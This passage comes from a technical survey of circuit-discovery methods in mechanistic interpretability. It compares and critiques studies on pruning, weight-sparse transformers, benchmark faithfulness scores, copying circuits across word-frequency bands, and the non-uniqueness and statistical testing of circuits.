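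$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{complete}}=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{K}\log p_{\text{complement}}(y_k\mid x)$$

This term is smallest when the complement gives all $K$ possible answers equal probability. The search therefore aims to find a circuit that can do the task alone and whose removal leaves the rest of the model at chance.

On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, DiscoGP kept 1.8% of the weights and 2.0% of the edges, and the resulting circuit was 100% accurate. An ACDC circuit with 2.5% of the edges scored 51.6%, about the same as guessing. On factual questions such as the capital of Canada, DiscoGP scored 98.5% and ACDC 0.1%. Yu and colleagues conclude that the well-known circuits from patching studies are not faithful, because they can barely perform their tasks in isolation.

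Their tests set everything outside the circuit to zero, whereas ACDC chose its edges while everything outside the circuit took values from altered prompts. The low scores therefore show only that ACDC's circuits need those values. Wang and colleagues never claimed that their 26 heads could work alone, and they left every MLP layer in place. The 51.6% figure is also for a circuit that ACDC found, not for those 26 heads.

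Yu and colleagues reply that patching is too lenient because the replacement values still carry information about the task. On the name task, values from an altered prompt had an average cosine similarity of 0.996 with the originals, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. But altered prompts are supposed to preserve everything except the information under study. Two vectors of length 1 with a similarity of 0.996 differ by a vector of length 0.09, and that difference could hold all the information about which name occurs twice.

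The complement test doesn't favour DiscoGP on this task either. Accuracy fell to 49.2% without its circuit and 50.6% without ACDC's, so by this measure both circuits are necessary. DiscoGP's perfect score is also partly due to its freedom to mask individual weights. Such a mask can turn a random network into a good translator, so it could well improve on GPT-2's own handling of names.

### Training a model to have small circuits

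All these searches return large circuits because ordinary transformers spread each computation over many connections. To avoid this, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-2-style models on Python code and, after every update, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had only a few input and output connections.

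The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they learned a mask over very small nodes, such as single neurons and channels of an attention head, and replaced removed nodes with their average values. At the same level of task performance, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted text equally well. Removing a circuit from the sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task.

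The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges and works in two steps:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal as its key, so the last position attends to the opening mark. It uses the second signal as its value, so it copies the type of mark and the model predicts the matching one.

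The parts involved have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 in the circuit, which leaves only 32 others that could complicate this explanation.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with "]" or "]]". One attention head averages a signal for "[" over all the preceding tokens, and a later head predicts "]]" if the average is high enough. Because two open brackets among 40 tokens give the same average as one among 20, Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would wrongly close long nested lists with a single bracket. They also predicted that a stray "[" in an earlier comment would make it close a simple list with two. Both predictions were correct for the unpruned model. Friedman and colleagues could not make such a prediction for their bracket models.

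Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed total size, sparser models have smaller circuits but predict text less well. Larger sparse models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues could not keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists both problems. Interpreting one of the simpler circuits by hand took about a day, and a third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, was only partly clear.

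Gao and colleagues also tried to connect sparse models to ordinary dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with maps that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. They call these results preliminary.

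### Small circuits that generalise differently from the model

A small, readable circuit can still be the wrong one. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple stories and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. Drori then applied the pruning method to a nonsensical task, in which the circuit had to predict "is" after a sentence opening with a male name and "when" after one with a female name. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the sensible version, which predicts "he" or "she". The nonsense circuit is larger, but there is no reason to expect the model to contain it. The study of personality subnetworks in Llama-3-8B lacked such a control.

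Another of Drori's experiments tests generalisation directly. In prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him", to match the first name. The prompts used for pruning always contained one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name or by choosing the pronoun that does not fit the second. Only matching the first name works when both names have the same gender. The full model gave the right answer 89% of the time with names of different genders and 81% with names of the same gender, so it mostly matched the first name.

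Drori pruned this model 100 times with different seeds, and 77 runs reached the required performance. On prompts with two names of the same gender, many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero. As with BERT's subnetworks on HANS, the pruning data could not distinguish a good rule from a shortcut. Unlike those subnetworks, these circuits are small enough to read, so someone who examined one that fails on these prompts would find a clear explanation of a rule that the model does not follow.

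Normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size before the model's final output, may be part of the problem. After pruning, few nodes contribute to the answer, but normalisation can amplify their weak signal enough to determine it. When Drori fixed the scale at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better than before in a larger model but worse in a smaller one.

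Drori set removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Drori suggests that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. Drori's results are therefore a warning about choosing circuits by size and task performance, and do not refute Gao and colleagues' circuits for quotation marks and brackets. Gao and colleagues checked those circuits by patching, and the bracket circuit predicted new errors in the unpruned model.

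In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights without first choosing a task. They removed one weight at a time and asked a language model to write a short rule for when that weight matters, such as "after a word for speaking". To test a rule, they first removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, and then removed it only where the rule applied. A good rule should recover at least 75% of the weight's effect in the first test and at most 25% in the second.

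On text that the language model had not seen, 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from OpenAI's sparse model passed reliably, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model. Between two models with the same architecture, the figures were 9.6% for the sparse one and 1.5% for the dense one. So weight-sparse training seems to make a model's parts easier to understand, whatever the flaws of the pruning method. But most of the nonzero weights remain unexplained, and a rule for when a weight matters does not specify what the weight does.

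### How masks and attribution now compare

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compared circuit-finding methods on shared tasks and models. Their measure of faithfulness, $f$, is 0 for a model with every component ablated and 1 for a circuit with the same logit difference as the full model. They calculate it for circuits of many sizes, where $k$ is the share of edges kept, and combine the results into two scores:

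$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) increases with the circuit's logit difference, even when that exceeds the full model's. The circuit–model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuit's logit difference is from the model's in either direction, so lower is better. For example, leaving the negative name mover heads out of a GPT-2 circuit can improve CPR but worsen CMD.

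EAP-IG did best on average. Uniform Gradient Sampling, the mask-learning method tested, ran only on the two smaller models because it needs so much memory. Its CMD was about as good as EAP-IG's on indirect object identification (0.03 for both on GPT-2 small) but worse on multiple-choice questions (0.20 against 0.08 on Qwen-2.5-0.5B). Edge Pruning was not among the methods originally compared. Patching every edge individually measures each edge's effect exactly, but it did not always give the best results, because the edges' separate effects need not predict the effect of removing many at once.

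*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later entry in which Mondorf and colleagues combined the two approaches, using EAP-IG's scores as the starting point for Edge Pruning's switches. This raised CPR on the name task in GPT-2 small from 1.85 to 2.37. CMD stayed at 0.03, so the hybrid's circuits favoured the right name more strongly but matched the model no better.

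In 2026, mask learning took the lead on CPR by a wide margin. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, reported an average of 5.6 on the benchmark's leaderboard, against 1.95 for the next method. Most mask methods need a new search for each circuit size. Theirs learns one score $S_i$ per component or edge and draws a random size $n$, the number of parts to keep, at every training step. The switches are then

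$$m_i=\sigma(S_i+c_n),\qquad \sum_i m_i=n,$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and the constant $c_n$ makes the switches add up to the chosen size. A part with a higher score is always more fully switched on, so the scores rank all the parts, and researchers can read off a circuit of any size.

A circuit that matched the model at every size would have a CPR of about 1. The average of 5.6 means that these circuits typically exaggerate the model's preference for the right answer more than fivefold, so it does not show that they are the most faithful. Arora and colleagues trained the scores to maximise the logit difference, which raises CPR. Mueller and colleagues instead trained their mask method to preserve the model's behaviour, and they note that this put it at a disadvantage on CPR.

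Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR because logit differences have no upper limit and large circuits dominate the average. They propose a measure that gives more weight to small circuits and is based on how often a circuit prefers the right answer. On that measure, their standard method did better than integrated gradients, the technique behind EAP-IG, or slightly worse, depending on which parts of the model they scored. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) concludes that methods that optimise all the edges together tend to do better than other methods. But the size of the advantage depends on the measure.

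Attribution and mask learning are also mathematically related. Arora and colleagues prove that after a single step of ordinary gradient descent, their learned scores equal, on average, a version of integrated gradients. Further training lets the scores reflect how parts interact. In this sense, attribution is the first step of learning a mask, and choosing between them depends mainly on computation and accuracy.

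A more lasting difference is in what researchers claim about the parts they find. Bhaskar and colleagues used a learned mask on CodeLlama, and their result supports the claim that 1,464 edges are nearly enough to evaluate short logical expressions. It gives no reason to expect success or failure on longer ones. Gao and colleagues also used learned masks, but they could say what each part computes in the list-closing model, so they could predict which lists it would close wrongly.

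## Sequence copying: different circuits for the same computation

Repeated searches for the same behaviour often return different circuits that are about equally faithful, as Edge Pruning did in GPT-2. So when searches on two kinds of input return different circuits, the model may still be using the same mechanism on both. Finding a single circuit does not establish that there is only one mechanism either, because a circuit can combine mechanisms that the model uses on different inputs.

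### Seventy-five circuits for one task

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) changed the input while keeping the task the same. Each prompt consists of five random words, a target word, ten other random words and then the first five words again. The model has to predict the target, and because the words are random, meaning and grammar don't help. In a shortened example, "lamp river stone table green lamp river" should be followed by "stone".

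The researchers sorted words by how often they occur in The Pile, the Pythia models' training text, and made four bands of 703 words each, with the same mix of word lengths in every band. For a fifth condition, they drew words from all four bands, choosing common words more often. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using three fresh sets of prompts for each condition, which produced 75 circuits.

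The four larger models got at least 92.9% of the prompts right in every band. Their circuits kept at least 80% of that accuracy, and removing a circuit from the model reduced accuracy to almost zero. The table compares the circuits' structure with their accuracy. Overlap is the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either circuit.

| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
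|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band, and the difference was statistically reliable in every model. Circuits for rarer words were also larger in the four bigger models. Each circuit still worked almost as well on the other conditions as on its own, even though the structural differences alone might suggest that the models have partly separate machinery for rare and common words. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch "phantom specialization".

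In the 1.4B model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands scored only 71.7% on rare words, a difference the averages don't show. The researchers attribute this asymmetry to size, since the rarer-band circuits are larger and contain most of the edges in the smaller ones.

Word frequency does affect how late the model's best guess settles. When the guess is read off after each layer, it settles 78% to 90% of the way through the layers for rare words, compared with 61% to 72% for common words. This delay was already present in the full models, and its cause is unclear.

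### The edges that most circuits share

By themselves, the edges that appeared in all five conditions kept 71% of the circuits' accuracy in the 70M model but only 14% in the 1.4B model. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added the edges that appeared in three or four conditions, they closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70M. Edges found in only one condition therefore added almost nothing. They scored 0% by themselves, and only 1% to 2% of them appeared in all three searches for their condition.

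The edges common to all five conditions include most of the induction mechanism, which finds the earlier match and copies what followed. In the 1B model, every head the researchers labelled an induction head belonged to this group. The edges found in only one condition came disproportionately from heads that attend to the first token or spread their attention widely.

To measure how far a band's extra edges help elsewhere, the researchers compared two gains in accuracy:

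$$\text{transfer efficiency}=\frac{\text{average gain on the other four conditions}}{\text{gain on the edges' own condition}}$$

Each gain is relative to the edges common to all five conditions. A value near 100% means the extra edges help in all five conditions, and a value near 0% means they help only in the condition where the search found them. The values ranged from 81% in the 70M model to 97% in the 1.4B model.

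These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. The paper describes the added edges as unique to one band, but in every model, adding them closes the whole gap between the common edges and the full circuit on that band. It also reports that edges unique to one condition contribute almost nothing to that gap. The researchers therefore seem to have added all of a circuit's remaining edges, including those it shares with two or three other conditions. If so, transfer efficiency mostly repeats the finding that whole circuits work on other bands. The result for edges shared by at least three conditions is better evidence that the unique edges aren't needed.

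Repeating the search within one band changed the circuits almost as much as changing the band. In the 1.4B model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits for a band. Yet these circuits performed about equally well on one another's prompts, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017. ACDC makes a permanent decision about each edge in turn, so if two edges can do the same job, a slight difference in the prompts can determine which one it keeps.

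The circuits still did slightly better on their own band, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. The researchers attribute this advantage to resample ablation, because it disappeared when they replaced removed values with zeros. However, the three largest models barely worked with zeros, so this is a poor test for them. With averages instead of zeros, the advantage in those three models was larger, at 5 to 7 points, but not statistically significant. The circuits may therefore still specialise slightly by frequency.

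The researchers also copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In models above 70M parameters, the output then switched to the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, just as often between bands as within one. They take this as causal evidence that the bands' internal states are interchangeable. However, the copying worked best in late layers, where the residual stream may already contain the answer, so two different mechanisms could pass this test by writing the same answer in the same format.

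### Keeping components or keeping connections

How well a circuit seems to work depends on what researchers keep when they run it. Suppose component A reads the repeated words in the prompt and sends a signal to B and C, which both send results to the output. The search selects two of the four connections, A→B and C→output.

| Connection | Selected by the search | Edge-level evaluation | Source-level evaluation |
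|---|---|---|---|
| A→B | Yes | Kept | Kept |
| A→C | No | Removed | Kept |
| B→output | No | Removed | Removed |
| C→output | Yes | Kept | Kept |

Edge-level evaluation keeps only the selected connections. A's signal reaches B but not the output, so the circuit fails. Source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected outgoing connection. This restores A→C, and the circuit works because A now has a path to the output, although the search never selected that path.

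Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the difference using the edges common to all five conditions. In the 1.4B model, those edges scored about 12% with edge-level evaluation and about 97% with source-level evaluation, an inflation of 85 percentage points. In the 70M model, the inflation was 22 points. These figures apply to deliberately incomplete circuits, whereas a full circuit that scores 88% with edge-level evaluation can gain at most 12 points.

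The researchers recommend reporting edge-level results and treating source-level results as an upper bound. But edge-level scores are sometimes higher than component-level ones. When Miller and colleagues tested GPT-2's circuit for indirect object identification, it scored higher when they removed edges than when they removed whole components. When they removed edges at specific token positions, its median score was well over 100% of the full model's. Their score, the logit difference, can increase when a circuit loses connections that favour the wrong name.

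### A task with two known mechanisms

Finding no difference between mechanisms is weak evidence unless the tests can detect one, so Bayat Makou and colleagues built a task in which the first token of the prompt selects one of two rules. Under the first rule, the model must find the earlier occurrence of the last token and copy what followed it. Under the second, it must ignore the rest of the prompt and give an answer from a fixed table memorised in training.

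They trained ten transformers with four layers each, and seven learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, they removed either the attention heads or the MLP layers from layers 1 to 3. In six of the seven models, removing the heads damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and removing the MLP layers did the reverse. These six models therefore used different components for the two rules.

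The circuit search detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.789 and worked almost perfectly on each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211, compared with the 0.141 expected from their sizes alone. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −6%, so the components specific to one rule did not help with the other.

This shows that the tests can detect a large difference between mechanisms. The researchers acknowledge that it does not show the tests would distinguish mechanisms that compete naturally in a pretrained model. A heuristic and a better rule might share most of their heads, as they may in BERT, which would make them much harder to separate than copying and a memorised table.

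On a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject, the circuits again transferred well between bands, and edges shared by at least three conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. This time, circuits from different bands differed about as much as repeated circuits from the same band, so there was little apparent specialisation to explain. Circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger. In one model, Pythia-410M, circuits had a small but statistically significant advantage on their own band.

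The study covers one family of models and one kind of variation in the input. Its main transfer test could reliably detect only advantages of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. ACDC also keeps or removes each edge for all token positions at once, so two bands could use the same edge at different positions without the test revealing it. For a similar reason, the test would miss two different computations inside one attention head.

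### One circuit that combines two mechanisms

The opposite error arises when a dataset contains examples that the model handles in different ways. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) created such a dataset by mixing equal parts of two tasks, addition and finding which object is in a given box. They used EAP-IG to select the top 5% of edges in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then tested each circuit on both tasks, where a score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model.

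| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The single-task circuits failed on each other's prompts, but the mixed circuit did at least as well as either of them. Of its edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither. The mixed circuit is therefore mostly a combination of the other two, which can't be inferred from its high faithfulness.

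EAP-IG produces this result because it averages each edge's score over all the prompts. An edge that scores 10 on addition and 0 on boxes averages 5, which still ranks it above an edge that scores 1 on both tasks. A single list therefore contains the important edges for both.

Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it did worse on another variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than chance could explain. They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs both circuits transferred, in 86 only one did, and in 7 neither did. For example, one circuit for the box task in Qwen2.5-7B had a faithfulness of 0.93 when the question was about the first object in the list, but 0.27 when about the eighth.

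The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are the best evidence of different mechanisms. The 86 one-way cases are ambiguous, as Rai and colleagues recognise, because one mechanism may include the other. In Pythia-1.4B, the copying circuits for common words did poorly on rare words, apparently because they were smaller. A one-way failure may therefore mean only that one circuit left out some useful edges.

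Edge overlap was again a poor predictor of transfer. Its median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that did not transfer at all.

To address this, Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before searching for circuits. Their method scores every edge on each prompt separately, groups prompts whose important edges are similar, and finds a circuit for each group. It separated the mixed tasks perfectly. Among the seven pairs with no transfer, it produced clearly different circuits for the two variants in four and less clearly different ones in a fifth, while random grouping showed a boundary between the variants in two. For the other pairs, it was not consistently better than random grouping. The researchers also gave the method the number of variants in advance, so for now its groups are best treated as hypotheses to test.

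### How many explanations fit one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively, to see how many explanations can fit one network. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it that each computed XOR perfectly alone. The neurons in each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in 535.8 ways on average, which gives about 45,500 explanations.

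They also started from the other direction, with two possible algorithms, and looked for places in the network that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. For example, one can compute XOR as "at least one input is 1, but not both" or as "the first is 1 and the second is not, or the reverse". Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether. These fits passed causal tests, in which changing an internal value in the network had the same effect as changing the corresponding step in the algorithm.

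As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Networks trained on up to four logic gates at once had fewer interpretations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. It is unclear how these results apply to language models, which are much larger but also learn far more.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it matters if an explanation is unique. If researchers only want to predict or control a model, several explanations may serve equally well. This is easy to accept for XOR, because there is nothing to predict beyond its four possible inputs. For a language model, the choice of explanation could matter for generalisation, because two explanations could make the same predictions for every sentence tested so far but different predictions for a new kind of sentence.

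*All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports a related result in GPT-2. The researchers searched for a subgraph that identifies indirect objects, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first subgraph's edges. The two subgraphs had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, yet both ranked the correct name above the incorrect one on every prompt. A third subgraph had only three edges, and the search still found other subgraphs that worked when any one of those edges was excluded.

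The researchers conclude that such mechanisms coexist in normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over after damage. Their own ablation test makes this doubtful. Removing the first subgraph left more than 90% of the second one's edges intact, but accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as guessing between two names. If the two mechanisms were independent, the second should have kept working. Perhaps the 96 shared edges are essential, or other parts of the model outweigh the second subgraph's output when they are switched on. The learned mask may also have created the second subgraph.

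### Scores and statistical tests

A circuit's measured quality depends on many choices besides whether to remove components or connections. Miller and colleagues list six, including which replacement values to use and whether to ablate at every token position. No two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed made the same set of choices. The published score for the indirect-object circuit is 87% of the full model's logit difference. Other reasonable combinations of these choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

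The score also depends on whether you average before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the per-prompt percentages gave substantially higher scores for the real circuit. They also found that scores varied widely between prompts, so a good average can result from errors in opposite directions.

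Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced single scores with three statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the examples.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's performance should be unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant edge that the researchers have added at random.

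They applied the tests to six known circuits. Two came from the compiled models. The induction and docstring circuits came from small trained transformers. The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a description of a Python function.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled models | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
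| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect objects (GPT-2 small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later years (GPT-2 small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two GPT-2 circuits failed every test. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the first and 50% from the second with little effect on faithfulness. But both circuits were still more faithful than random circuits that contained 90% of the model's edges.

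A pass is harder to interpret. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests if they find no significant difference or relationship, which can also happen when a test is too weak to detect one. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. None of the three tests checks whether another circuit would also pass.

### Certifying a circuit's stability

One response to unstable searches is to keep only the components that almost every search selects. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) do this by deleting a random part of the dataset, running an existing search on the rest, and repeating this 1,000 times. A component enters the circuit if they can conclude with 99.9% confidence that the search would select it in more than a share $\tau$ of all possible runs. If neither selection nor rejection is that consistent, the method abstains and leaves the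 component out.

They prove that these decisions would stay the same after any $r$ additions, deletions or replacements in the dataset, where

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}}\right\rfloor$$

and $p_{\text{del}}$ is the probability of deleting each example. With their usual settings for images, $\tau=0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}}=0.6$, the fraction is 1.17, so the guarantee covers one change. Deleting more examples per run extends it, but leaves each search with less data. On large enough datasets, they could guarantee stability against up to 59 changes.

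In GPT-2 small, the certified circuits were as accurate as ordinary EAP-IG circuits on three tasks while using 58%, 38% and 75% fewer edges. In image recognition, they also did better on unfamiliar kinds of picture. For one set of difficult photographs, accuracy was 94% with certified circuits, 60% with ordinary ones and 7% with the full model.

The last comparison is a reason for caution, because Anani and colleagues built a separate circuit for each class of object and tested it on pictures of that class. A circuit that answers "crocodile" too readily would therefore score well on crocodiles. A circuit that recognises 94% of pictures may be useful, but it does not explain how the model handles them if the model recognises only 7%.

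The guarantee covers changes to the dataset, but a mechanism that is stable under those changes is not necessarily unique. A dataset split evenly between addition and box problems stays roughly balanced after random deletion, so a circuit that combines two mechanisms could be certified as stable. The method could also discard something essential. If two edges can do the same job and the search picks each one half the time, neither reaches the threshold, so the certified circuit contains neither.

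### Testing BERT's subnetworks on one another's strengths

The copying circuits had different edges but could replace one another. The pruned BERT subnetworks of Bhaskar and colleagues performed equally well on MNLI, but they aren't interchangeable on unfamiliar sentences, because one did better on the "if" sentences and another on the swaps.

The copying comparison is less demanding than the HANS one, because every band of words requires the same copying rule, whereas the sentences in HANS break a shortcut that usually works on MNLI. The copying study came closest to testing an unfamiliar structure when it removed the ten words in the middle of the prompt. A circuit that ACDC found in Pythia-160M using standard prompts scored 88.9% on this version, about the same as the full model. It is unknown whether the copying circuits would still agree on prompts where copying is the wrong response.

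BERT's subnetworks may also differ because each pruning run discarded a different part of a single mechanism, rather than because the full model contains two. In that mechanism, different heads would handle "if" and swapped nouns but work with the same core heads. All the subnetworks share nine heads, which fits this explanation. But pruning kept or removed whole heads, so two subnetworks could contain the same nine and still depend on different connections between those heads.

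Two experiments could help separate these possibilities. The first would combine the heads that most of the twelve subnetworks kept and test the result on HANS, much as Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the edges shared by most conditions. If that subnetwork handled both kinds of sentence about as well as the full model, the individual failures would look like accidents of pruning. The second would take the heads kept by the subnetwork that was better at "if" sentences but not by the one that was better at swaps, and remove only those heads from the full model. If accuracy then fell on the "if" sentences but not on the swaps, that would show that the full model depends on those heads for "if" sentences. Researchers would still have to trace what the heads receive from the shared core to show that they form a separate mechanism.
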